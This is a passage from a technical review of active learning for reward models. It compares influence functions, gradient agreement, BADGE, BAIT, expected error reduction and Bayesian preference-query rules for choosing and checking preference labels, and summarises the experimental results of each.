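Even a moderately accurate estimate may be good enough to find bad labels. Min and colleagues tested this on reward models based on Llama-3-8B, using 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. In one experiment, they chose 20% of the pairs at random and made the longer answer the winner in each, which changed 6.56% of all the labels. In another, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more flattering answer, as rated by two language models.

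They then estimated how much each training label raised or lowered the loss on a small, clean validation set, and treated the labels that raised it most as suspect. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the one for flattery contained 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer had won.

Min and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method rates a random flipped label as more suspect than a random unflipped one. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, where 0.5 is chance. The other scoring methods, including the distance between a pair's internal representation and those of the clean pairs, the model's confidence in the label, and entropy, reached about 0.6. Influence also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false alarm rate, by 5.3% for length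 and 14.8% for flattery.

The result for length is less impressive than it looks, because every flipped label favours the longer answer. A rule that flagged every pair in which the longer answer won would catch all the flipped labels, along with most of the unflipped ones, and would have an AUC of about 0.64 without computing any gradients. Influence does better than that, but it relies on a validation set in which short answers win, and someone has to suspect a bias towards length before building one. Entropy's low score is not evidence against uncertainty sampling, because entropy doesn't depend on the label and so cannot reveal that a label is wrong.

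An AUC of 0.80 also produces many false alarms when flipped labels are rare. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the developer flags as many labels as there are flipped ones, only about a third of the flagged labels will be flipped.

Min and colleagues also looked for errors that were already in Anthropic's data. They took the 100 labels with the most harmful estimated influence on the short-winner set and asked people to judge the pairs again. The annotators considered 47 of the labels wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100, they considered 13 wrong. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence that influence finds real labelling errors in preference data. But deleting all 100 flagged pairs would also remove the 38 labels that the annotators considered right.

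The results depended heavily on the choice of validation set. About 50 clean pairs were enough to detect the bias. The whole validation set, which included pairs in which the longer answer had won, worked less well. A validation set from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, lowered the AUC for length to 0.620. Min and colleagues also corrected some suspect labels and retrained, which improved accuracy on the short-winner and low-flattery sets. But they had used those same sets to choose the labels, so the improvement may not carry over to other pairs.

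### Teaching a simulated labeller

In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both used the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and at first agreed with Alice on about 73% of them. Alice labelled only a validation set of about 430 pairs.

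The procedure estimated how each of Bob's labels affected the reward model's loss on Alice's pairs. It then trained a simple classifier on the four ratings to separate his helpful labels from his harmful ones, and used the classifier to adjust his weights. Over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8%, while two methods based on distances between internal representations lowered it. The procedure worked with as few as 50 of Alice's labels.

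But the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Correcting many labels evidently helped little because the model could already learn much of Alice's taste from Bob's imperfect labels. The simulation is also an easy test of the method, because real experts and non-experts may disagree about whether an answer is correct, as well as about how much correctness matters.

### Pruning harmful pairs

If influence can identify harmful labels, removing them should improve the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. To save computation, they gave the model the summaries without the source texts. They estimated each label's average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful labels and retrained from the original checkpoint.

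Removing 10% of the labels by influence raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which is not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Removing the same share by gradient similarity, the inner product of gradients without the inverse Hessian, did about as well as removing labels at random.

Gradient similarity, however, was better than influence at finding helpful labels, which is closer to what active learning needs, even though it takes less compute. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of labels that gradient similarity rated most helpful, the new model did no better than chance. Removing the 30% that influence rated most helpful lowered accuracy only to about 56%.

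Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that helpful examples lie where the loss is fairly flat, so the inverse Hessian makes little difference there. That would explain why gradient similarity works for helpful labels, but not why influence does worse or why the two methods hardly agree on which labels are best. A poor approximation of the curvature is another possible reason. The experiment used only one small dataset and one small model, so it cannot settle the question.

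### Choosing problems by gradient agreement

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and a judge marks its answers right or wrong. The method computes the direction in which training on each problem would move the model's parameters. It then selects the problems whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to the average direction for a small set of trusted validation problems. This measure does not depend on how far training would move the parameters. The method recomputes both directions as the model changes.

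In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced the marks on half of a set of mathematics problems with coin tosses. They compared their method, gradient agreement, with random choice and with a counterpart of uncertainty sampling that selects problems the model solves about half the time. At the start, 82% of the problems chosen by this half-solved rule had random marks, compared with 18% of those chosen by gradient agreement. After 100 training steps, average test accuracy was 44.4% with gradient agreement, 37.2% with random choice and 15.2% with the half-solved rule.

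The test was close to the worst case for the half-solved rule, because a coin toss makes any problem look half solved. On a large collection of web problems without added noise, the averages were much closer, at 47.1%, 45.0% and 44.3%. Still, the rule failed as Kaufmann and colleagues' objection to entropy would predict.

Gradient agreement uses the marks to distinguish corrupted problems from sound ones. Random marks push the parameters in a random direction, which rarely matches the direction for the validation problems. The judge had marked every attempt before the method chose anything, so the method used feedback that a developer deciding which human labels to buy would not yet have. The method increased the computation needed for training by about 65%.

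### What changes before the label exists

Once a preference pair has a label, its influence has a sign, so the developer can tell whether the label helps or harms. Suppose a clean set shows that some reward gap should be wider, and let t be the gradient of that gap. Suppose also that tᵀΣg is 1 for a training pair, and that the model gives the pair's first output a 0.9 probability of being preferred. A label for the first output is mildly helpful, widening the target gap by 0.1, while a label for the second is very harmful, narrowing it by 0.9.

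Before a pair is labelled, the changes from its two possible labels average to zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities, as they do for any pair. The average size of the change, 0.18, shows that the label would affect the target, but not whether it would improve it. A flipped label is suspect because its change has the wrong sign, but the sign is unknown until the pair is labelled. The detection and pruning results depend on the sign, so they do not show that the size would be a good guide for buying labels.

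Predicting the effect of new labels is also harder than predicting the effect of deletions. In the retraining tests, the model had already fitted the examples that the researchers deleted. A new label can contradict a confident prediction, and the straight-line approximation is least reliable for such labels. Success at predicting deletions is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the surprising labels that would change a reward model most.

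A developer may also lack a trusted validation set. They could hold out some of the ordinary labels instead, but if the labellers favour long answers, the held-out labels will have the same bias. A new label that strengthens the bias would then appear to lower the validation loss.

### A small expert-labelled set as the target

A developer with a budget of 1,000 expert labels could use the first 50 for a target set. In the simplest version, a representative set of unlabelled pairs is enough, because the fall in variance of a target's reward gap does not depend on which output won.

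The expert labels add information about where the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives one output a 0.99 probability of being preferred, but the expert prefers the other. The usual weight on this target pair is pq, or 0.99 × 0.01, which is about 0.01. The slope of the pair's loss under the expert's label is 0.99, so using the slope as the weight would make the pair count 100 times as much. The selection rule would then favor candidates whose labels are relevant to the mistake.

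*PRISM* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data by influence, uses the reverse weighting. It builds its target from examples with one good and one bad response, and gives more weight to those where the model already leans towards the good response, because changing the model there increases its objective faster. A confident mistake would therefore get little weight.

Reweighting the targets does not correct the candidates' probabilities. If the model makes the same confident mistake on a candidate pair, that pair's pq is still close to zero. The expert set can help here too, by showing how often confident predictions are right. If predictions near 0.99 are right only 80% of the time, the average size of a candidate's effect on the target is (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99)·|tᵀΣg|, or 0.21|tᵀΣg|, about ten times what the model's own probabilities give. With 50 labels, this accuracy estimate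 is rough, since only some of the pairs will have confident predictions.

A small target set may be enough if the goal is narrow. Yang and colleagues used validation sets of 10, 30 and 100 problems to select training data for a number game. Test accuracy was 32.7%, 32.1% and 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. A reward model for expert judgment in general has a wider goal, and a target set of 50 pairs could easily miss an important kind of answer. The selection rule would then not take into account whether a pair is relevant to that kind of answer.

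The developer should keep the target pairs out of the training data. Once the model has fitted their labels, their loss gradients shrink towards zero and no longer indicate where the model is wrong. Holding these pairs out uses 5% of the label budget, and their labels might be worth more as training data. Yang and colleagues found that training directly on their validation problems raised accuracy on those problems, but the gains carried over to other tests less well than when they used the problems to select training data. However, their method could choose from thousands of problems that were already marked, so the comparison may not hold when every additional label costs as much as a target label.

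The existing results apply more directly to checking labels that a developer has already bought. Suppose crowdworkers have labelled a large dataset and an expert can recheck 100 pairs at $50 each. If the error rates match those in Min and colleagues' survey, the expert would find 47 wrong labels by checking pairs selected by influence and 13 by checking random pairs, at a cost of $106 per error instead of $385. Whether correcting them is worth the money depends on how much the reward model improves, and neither the 2.2% gain in the simulation nor the 1.5% gain from pruning suggests a large improvement.

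## Results from ordinary classification tasks

Researchers have compared these criteria most directly on classification, where a label names a category rather than the better of two outputs. Most of the comparisons are label-reveal experiments, in which the dataset is already labeled but each label stays hidden until the selection rule selects that example. Researchers can then run many rules on the same data and compare the resulting models.

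### Early tests on text

Roy and McCallum tested expected error reduction with a naive Bayes classifier that had to decide which of two internet newsgroups a post came from. The classifier started with six labelled posts, and up to 100 more were chosen, one at a time, from a training set of 1,000. On groups about computer graphics and a windowing system, expected error reduction reached 77.2% accuracy after 16 chosen labels. A version of query by committee that favours typical posts needed 68 to do the same. On two groups that are harder to tell apart, expected error reduction took about 42 labels to reach 75%, and the committee took about 70.

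On the easier task, an average of 9.8 of the first ten posts the method chose were FAQs, tutorials or how-to guides, compared with 5.8 for the committee. Such posts contain much of a group's vocabulary, so a single label probably gave the classifier information about many words.

A third test used job advertisements for six types of engineer, with 500 advertisements of each type, and the classifier had to separate one type from the other five. A classifier that always answered "one of the other five" would have scored 83%. Expected error reduction reached 82% accuracy after 5 labels, while random choice and the committee both needed 36, so the large saving was in reaching an accuracy just below that baseline.

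Roy and McCallum also tried estimating the error by counting likely mistakes instead of using the logarithmic loss. That version did no better than random choice, and they had no explanation.

Settles and Craven ran a much broader comparison on sequence labelling, in which a model marks certain words in a text, such as the names of people or genes. They tested 15 selection rules and two baselines on eight text collections, using conditional random fields, a standard model for such tasks at the time. Each run started with 5 labelled texts and added up to 150 more in batches of five. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, which plots F1 as labelled texts are added, so the maximum score is 150. F1 combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds.

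| Selection rule | Average score | Time to choose a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.1 | – |
| Longest text first | 83.9 | – |
| Expected gradient length | 90.0 | 8 to 10 minutes, over 30 on large collections |
| Fisher information ratio | 90.0 | 8 to 10 minutes, over 30 on large collections |
| Least confidence (uncertainty sampling) | 91.6 | under a minute |
| Best query-by-committee rule | 91.6 | 3 to 4 minutes, up to 20 |
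| Information density | 92.2 | under a minute, after up to 2 hours of preparation |

Expected gradient length beat random choice on seven of the eight collections, but least confidence beat expected gradient length on seven of the eight. The exception was a collection of texts about fruit flies, where the scores were 125.9 and 125.1. Settles and Craven concluded that expected gradient length was probably not worth the extra computation. The Fisher information ratio was the best rule on two collections but worse than random choice on another, which they suspect was due to the approximations needed to compute it.

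Information density had the highest average, but Settles and Craven combined it with an uncertainty score, not with expected gradient length. The result therefore does not show whether favouring typical examples would stop expected gradient length from selecting outliers.

Their results also show that correcting for text length can make selection worse. One uncertainty rule added up the entropy of every word's label and scored 90.7. When they divided the sum by the number of words, the score fell to 78.0, below random choice, and on one collection of news articles it fell from 89.7 to 38.9. The corrected rule tended to select short sentences with little or nothing to label. Scaling gradients to remove the effect of answer length could fail in the same way if longer answers are more informative.

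### BADGE and BAIT

Deep networks made retraining after every label impractical, so later rules had to choose large batches. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, introduced BADGE, which looks for gradients that are both long and different from one another:

1. Train the network on a small random set of labelled examples.
2. For each unlabelled example, treat the network's most likely label as correct and compute the loss gradient for the last layer only.
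3. Pick one example at random. Then pick each further example with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.
4. Obtain the labels, retrain the network from scratch and repeat.

No label gives a shorter gradient than the most likely one, so the length of that gradient is a cautious estimate of how much the true label would change the last layer. Step 3 keeps duplicates out of the batch. In the earlier example of two copies of one comparison, once the first copy is in the batch, the second is at distance zero from it and cannot be picked.

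Guessing the label can make step 3 treat two near-identical preference pairs as very different, although their labels would carry the same information. If the model gives the first output a probability of 0.51 in one pair and 0.49 in the other, the guessed labels differ, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Sampling by determinant would avoid this problem because a determinant ignores the sign of a gradient. Ash and colleagues tried that method too and found almost no difference in accuracy, so the problem may be harmless in practice.

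"Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds" compared seven rules for choosing which examples to label, in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. Each run started with 100 random labels, added batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and was repeated five times. BADGE had the best overall record. Margin sampling, which picks examples whose two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities, did about as well with batches of 100 and 1,000 but fell behind with batches of 10,000. With two possible labels, margin sampling picks the same examples as uncertainty sampling.

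Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, followed with BAIT, which looks for the batch with the lowest Fisher information ratio, using the whole pool as the target. It works as follows:

1. Compute the last-layer Fisher information of every example, and average it over the pool to get a target.
2. Start from the information in the existing labels, plus a small constant λ.
3. To fill a batch of B, add examples one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the ratio most, until there are 2B.
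4. Remove examples one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss raises the ratio least, until B remain.
5. Obtain the labels, retrain the network and recompute everything, because the features have changed.

Selecting examples one at a time has a guarantee for the determinant but not for this ratio. Adding too many examples and then pruning some compensates for this. Ash and colleagues found that the pruning sometimes helped.

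The BAIT experiments used image and tabular data, with 100 random labels to start and batches of 10, 100 and 1,000. Judged by the number of statistically significant wins, BAIT did better overall than BADGE, random choice, least confidence and Coreset, a diversity rule that spreads the batch across the network's embeddings. That number doesn't measure how many labels BAIT would save. The comparison also left out margin sampling, which had done about as well as BADGE at two of those batch sizes in earlier tests.

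In one simulation, each example contained exactly one of 100 features, some far more common than others. D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant, cycled through the features and gave each the same number of labels. BAIT gave more labels to the common features and had clearly lower prediction error. D-optimal design's lack of a target reduced its accuracy in this simulation because most test examples involved only a few features, although Shen and colleagues regard that lack as an advantage for reward models.

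Influence has had less testing as a rule for choosing which class labels to collect. *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (2021) compares its rule, ISAL, with Coreset. In one classification test, averaged over five runs, both started at 45.5% accuracy. After the first round of selection, ISAL reached 54.9% and Coreset 58.3%. Three rounds later, ISAL led 81.2% to 79.9%. Coreset doesn't use the model's predictions, so this comparison doesn't test whether influence beats uncertainty sampling.

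### Expected error reduction without retraining

Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022) adapted Roy and McCallum's criterion to deep networks in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*. They use many versions of the current network, all roughly consistent with the labels so far, instead of retraining one network for every possible label. They produce these versions with little computation by randomly switching off parts of the network while it makes predictions, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. A possible label then acts as evidence for some versions and against others.

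Suppose two versions of a reward model are equally plausible. For a candidate pair, the first version gives the first output a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Each version makes the same prediction for a target pair as for the candidate, so the average prediction for the target is 0.5. If a labeller prefers the first output of the candidate, the first version becomes nine times as plausible as the second, and the average prediction for the target rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the labeller prefers the second output, it falls to 0.18. Either way, the target's entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.47, so the candidate's score for this target is 0.22. A candidate to which both versions give 0.5 would score zero, because its label could not favour either version.

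Like query by committee, the rule favours pairs on which the versions disagree, but it counts only disagreement that is relevant to the targets. It needs no gradients. With 20 versions, 10,000 candidates and 500 targets, it takes 210,000 forward passes instead of 20,000 training runs. This is still about seven times as much compute as calculating one gradient per candidate. It takes far less compute when the language model is frozen and only a small network on top of it differs between versions.

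Mussmann and colleagues tested the rule on seven image datasets, each in two settings. The first labelled images came from the same source as the pool and test images in one setting, and from a different source in the other. The table tallies the results of the logarithmic-loss version in these 14 experiments. A win means that the averages differed by more than the sum of their standard deviations.

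| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| BALD (information gain about the parameters) | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Coreset | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| BADGE | 0 | 7 | 2 |

This is the best evidence from classification that expected error reduction can beat uncertainty sampling. The method's advantage over BALD was largest when the first labels came from a different source. This makes sense because BALD selects labels for the information they give about the parameters, whether or not that information affects predictions on the test images.

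BADGE never lost to it, but completed only nine of the 14 experiments. On two datasets, its computations had not finished after 14 days. The one loss to entropy was on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph tissue and the only one of the seven datasets with two classes. That loss may be weak evidence about preference pairs, which also have two classes, because Mussmann and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training and testing on Camelyon17 are unstable.

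They also explain a failure that had puzzled Roy and McCallum, whose version of the rule that counts likely mistakes did poorly on several datasets. That version responds only to targets near the decision boundary. Suppose the prediction for a target is 0.8 and a new label would move it to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability. The expected number of mistakes is 0.2 before the label and, on average, 0.2 after it, so the label appears worthless. But the entropy, which is the expected logarithmic loss, falls from 0.50 to an average of 0.47. Even a developer who evaluates a reward model by how often it picks the right winner should therefore use the logarithmic loss to select pairs.

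### A check with pretrained language models

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning for detecting hostility towards immigrants in comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for training. With each selection rule, the classifiers could train on 530 of these labels, starting with 30 and adding ten batches of 50. Hakimi and colleagues used four pretrained language models as classifiers and repeated each run ten times.

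None of the four rules tested (entropy, BALD, Coreset and BADGE) reliably beat random choice. Entropy came closest, with the best learning curve in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and label source, but its margins were small. With human labels, for example, its average score was 0.658, against 0.647 for random choice. BADGE did better than Coreset but no better than random choice.

Averaged over the four language models, the final F1 scores were:

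| Training labels | Cost | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, chosen at random | $44 | 0.691 |
| 530 human labels, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.707 |
| All 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.732 |
| 24,774 labels written by GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.750 |

The gain from entropy is small, but it is about two-fifths of the gain from collecting all 3,800 labels. It would be useful if it were dependable, but entropy was picked after the fact as the best of four rules, and when GPT-5.2 supplied the 530 labels, entropy averaged 0.706 and random choice averaged 0.704.

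Three of the four classifiers did better with labels written by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, than with the actively chosen human labels, and the fourth did about as well with either. Of the comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile and crowdworkers also judged, the crowdworkers confirmed only 61%. There were 47 times as many GPT-5.2 labels as human ones, which evidently made up for the errors. The result also depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the human labellers, since a single overall question worked less well with 3,800 labels.

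Hakimi and colleagues warn against generalizing from their result about random selection. A language model had already filtered the comments to those about immigration, so the pool was fairly uniform and had little diversity for Coreset or BADGE to exploit. They also cite earlier studies of text and multimodal tasks in which active learning frequently failed to beat random selection, often because of what the pool contained.

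### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference affected the results. A few, however, vary one condition at a time.

How much the selection rules differ depends heavily on the quality of the model's features. In the BAIT experiments, Ash and colleagues trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, each described by 128 numbers. These numbers came either from a network already trained on other labelled digits or from a random projection of the image. With the learned features, the rules performed similarly, and BAIT, BADGE and least confidence were all near the top. With the random features, BAIT performed best by a wide margin, but it lost that advantage when they removed its target.

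A pretrained language model resembles the version with learned features, so differences between rules should be small for reward models too. This fits the hate-speech results and the doubts that *Random Is Hard to Beat* raises about current language models. Diversity rules are especially sensitive to the features. In the BADGE experiments, Coreset often did worse than random choice on complex data when the network was not convolutional, because similar images did not reliably get similar embeddings.

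Batch size determines how much a selection rule gains from avoiding duplicates. BADGE's advantage over margin sampling appeared at 10,000 labels per batch, while a developer with a budget of 1,000 expert labels might buy 50 at a time. At batch sizes in that smaller range, uncertainty sampling performed about as well as BADGE and needed no gradients. But a pool of generated answers contains near-duplicates, so duplication may become a problem in much smaller batches.

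The number of labels collected so far also affects which rule does best. Ash and colleagues often found that diversity rules did better in early rounds and uncertainty rules did better later. The ISAL comparison shows a similar crossover, with Coreset ahead after one round. This is probably because the model's probabilities are unreliable when there are few labels. The studies started with 5 to 100 labels, so some of their disagreements may come from how long each rule worked with a poor model.

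Tuning can make a rule look better in a label-reveal experiment than it would be in use. A researcher can try ten settings on the same dataset without collecting more labels. A developer who changes a setting midway gets a different batch and has to have it labeled, which is why Ash and colleagues argue that a selection rule should need no tuning. Even ordinary training choices use labels. Hakimi and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 180 separate comments, each judged by at least three people. Those comments took at least 540 human judgments, more than the 530 labels in the training budget. The comparison between rules is still fair because all of them had this help, but such a classifier needs at least twice as much labeling as the stated budget.

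### From classes to preferences

Some of the differences between rules should shrink when there are only two possible labels. In Settles and Craven's experiments, the average score ranged from 78.0 to 91.6 depending only on the uncertainty measure. For preference pairs, the choice of measure does not affect how the pairs are ranked, so a rule's advantage over a poor uncertainty measure on a task with many classes may not carry over.

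BAIT's advantage over BADGE should shrink for a related reason. With ten classes, BADGE uses the gradient for only one label, whereas BAIT uses all ten. For a preference pair, the two possible gradients lie along the same line g, so BADGE loses no directions by guessing the label, although it still gets the weights wrong. BAIT also keeps its target, which mattered most with random features. Both rules need less computation for a preference pair because they can work with a single vector the length of the reward model's features. With ten classes, BADGE's gradients contain a block of numbers for every class, and BAIT takes roughly ten times as long as BADGE to select an example.

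Active learning can also help classification by finding examples of rare classes. When the task is to find names in text, for instance, random selection wastes labels on sentences that contain none. Preference labels have no rare class, because swapping the two outputs turns one label into the other. Some kinds of prompt are still rare in reward modeling, but a selection rule finds them only if it happens to give them high scores.

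Label noise is probably the most important difference between preference data and the image experiments, where almost everyone agrees on what a picture shows. The hate-speech study is closer to preference data, with labeller agreement of 0.43 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons, which is about 0.46 on a similar scale if chance agreement is one half. With this much noise, a rule that selects surprising labels will often select mistakes.

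The success of labels written by GPT-5.2 may not carry over to tasks that require expert judgment. A large language model can recognize hostility towards immigrants fairly well from written instructions. But if a developer wants a reward model to capture what specialists know and language models do not, 25,000 model-written labels would mostly train it to reproduce the language model's judgments.

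Mussmann and colleagues' experiments with labels from a different source resemble reward modelling in an important way, because the first preference pairs often come from an older language model than the one the reward model will score. As with the Fisher information ratio, a developer could use the current language model's answers as targets, but would have to replace them in every round, whereas the target images in the experiments came from a fixed source.

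## Results from simulated tasks with a known reward

When people supply the labels, researchers can check a reward model only against more human labels, because nobody knows the exact reward function behind a person's judgments. With a simulated labeller, the researcher chooses a hidden reward function, a program uses it to compare pairs of outputs, and the learner receives only the program's answers. The researcher can then compare the learned reward with the hidden one, count the wrong answers and repeat the experiment with a hundred other hidden rewards.

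Change-based selection for preferences began with experiments on simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. The outputs are trajectories, short records of what a robot or vehicle did. The reward is often a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. With so few weights, the learner can keep a large sample of reward functions that fit the answers so far. This sample represents the learner's belief, which shifts after each answer towards the functions that predicted it. The learner can then compute the effect of a label from the sample, without gradients or an inverse Hessian. Most of these experiments select one pair at a time, so redundancy within a batch does not arise.

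Below, p_θ is the probability that the first trajectory wins under one plausible parameter set θ, p̄ is the average of p_θ over the belief, and q̄ is 1 − p̄.

### Expected belief change

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed choosing the pair whose answer would change the belief most. If P is the current belief, and P₁ and P₂ are the beliefs after each possible answer, then

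expected belief change = p̄·∫|P₁(θ) − P(θ)| dθ + q̄·∫|P₂(θ) − P(θ)| dθ

By Bayes' rule, P₁(θ) is P(θ)·p_θ/p̄, and P₂(θ) is P(θ)·(1 − p_θ)/q̄. Substituting these makes both terms equal to the average of |p_θ − p̄|, so

expected belief change = 2 × average of |p_θ − p̄|

The rule therefore measures how much the plausible models disagree about the pair. Query by committee measures nearly the same thing when it ranks pairs by the variance of the predictions.

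In these experiments, the learner was trying to find a hidden target policy, a way of choosing actions, rather than a reward function. The simulated expert tended to prefer whichever trajectory was closer to what the target policy would have done. Wilson and colleagues tested expected belief change on four standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, random choice needed more than 500 answers to match the performance that expected belief change reached with 50. The gain was also large in Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole. It was slight in bicycle balancing. It was also slight in Acrobot, a swinging two-link robot, because random choice needed only 25 answers to find the target policy there.

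The tenfold saving in Mountain Car overstates the value of the selection formula, because random choice had worse candidates to choose from. Its trajectories came from policies drawn from the initial belief, before any answers, and many of these policies behaved almost identically. Expected belief change chose among trajectories from policies that fitted the answers so far. A simpler rule, query by disagreement, also drew its policies from the updated belief, and showed the expert a pair if the two policies behaved differently enough. Expected belief change did only slightly better than this rule in three of the problems and no better in bicycle balancing, and it took about ten times as long to compute.

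### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) replaced the target policy with a hidden reward function and introduced a rule called volume removal. Each answer reduces the weight of every reward function in proportion to the probability of the other answer under that function, and the total weight lost is the volume removed. They also constructed new trajectories for each question instead of picking them from a fixed pool. In a driving simulation, their method converged on the hidden reward faster than methods that didn't choose questions actively or didn't construct them.

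If the first trajectory wins, the volume removed is q̄, and if the second wins, it is p̄. The expected volume removed is

p̄·q̄ + q̄·p̄ = 2p̄q̄

which is the Gini score for uncertainty sampling, with the prediction averaged over the belief. Despite its name, volume removal ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does when it uses p̄.

Volume removal therefore has the same fault with near-duplicates. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a pair of identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score. Every reward function gives such a pair a probability of one half, so 2p̄q̄ is at its maximum of 0.5, although the answer reveals nothing. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. It could halve the range by asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second,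 but few people could see the difference. They argue that volume removal had worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best question usually got stuck before it found a useless one.

### Information gain

Their alternative is to maximize the expected information gain about the weights, the same quantity that D-optimal design approximates. For a preference pair, it can be written as

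information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_θ)

where H is the entropy of a prediction, measured here in bits. The first term is the score that uncertainty sampling uses. The second is the randomness that would remain in the answer if the learner knew the reward function. Subtracting it meets Kaufmann and colleagues' objection that entropy favours the comparisons people find hardest to make.

The three rules can be compared on a belief that contains just two equally plausible reward functions:

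| | Identical trajectories | Functions predict opposite winners | Functions predict the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, p_θ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.73 |
| Expected belief change | 0 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Volume removal gives the first two pairs the same score. The other two rules give the first pair a score of zero and favour the second. The second pair is also easy for the labeller because each function predicts a clear winner.

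Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 hidden weight vectors at random, and both rules chose from 500,000 candidate pairs. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the hidden and learned weights, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated labeller also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

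In a user study, each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that followed from the reward learned with information gain. Volume removal is a form of uncertainty sampling, so these results are evidence that a change-based rule can beat uncertainty sampling. However, the volume-removal questions included pairs that participants could not tell apart, and a developer could filter out such pairs without computing information gain.

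Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question has a cost, the learner selects the pair with the highest gain minus cost and stops when that difference is negative for every pair. Stopping then is optimal because no answer is expected to add more information later than it would now. However, the cost of a label is hard to express in bits. Bıyık and colleagues set the conversion by observing when the learned weights stopped approaching the hidden ones, which a developer with human labellers cannot do.

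### Differences that do not affect behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the parameters, including uncertainty that doesn't affect which outputs the model prefers. Suppose one reward function gives accuracy and length the weights (1, 2) and another gives them (3, 6). The second reward is always three times the first, so both functions rank all outputs the same way. For the last pair in the table, the reward gap is 1 under the first function and 3 under the second, which gives predictions of 0.73 and 0.95. The information gain from labeling this pair is 0.07 bits, even though the label cannot change any ranking.

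The fault is real, even though the size of the reward matters somewhat. In RLHF, tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting the penalty β to a third. Developers can adjust β themselves, so few would pay experts to determine the reward's size.

The fault does more harm when the reward model will score different outputs from those in the candidate pairs. Information gain, like D-optimal design, does not account for which outputs the model will score, so a label that reduces uncertainty about a weight ranks just as high when that weight has no effect on how those outputs compare.

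Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer define which differences matter. The developer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The score of a pair is

sum over both answers of E[P(answer|θ)·P(answer|θ′)·f(θ, θ′)] / E[P(answer|θ)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn independently from the current belief. The score is the similarity that two random draws from the belief are expected to have once the answer is known. One draw stands for the true reward function and the other for the learned one, so this is a relative of expected error reduction that avoids retraining. Setting f to the logarithm of the updated belief in θ gives information gain as a special case.

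To illustrate the rule, let f be 1 if two reward functions rank all outputs the same way and 0 otherwise. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 6) give the same ranking, so every pair scores 1 whatever the labeller answers, and no label would help. If two equally plausible functions rank outputs differently, two random draws from them match with probability 0.5. Labelling the second pair in the table would raise that probability to about 0.9.

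The experiments covered three tasks, each with a simulated labeller whose answers agreed with the hidden reward about 95% of the time:

- In an artificial task, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, and 10 of them had a different distribution in the outputs on which the reward would be used.
- In a feeding task, the learner had to find out where a patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed one model of robot arm, and the learned reward was for another.
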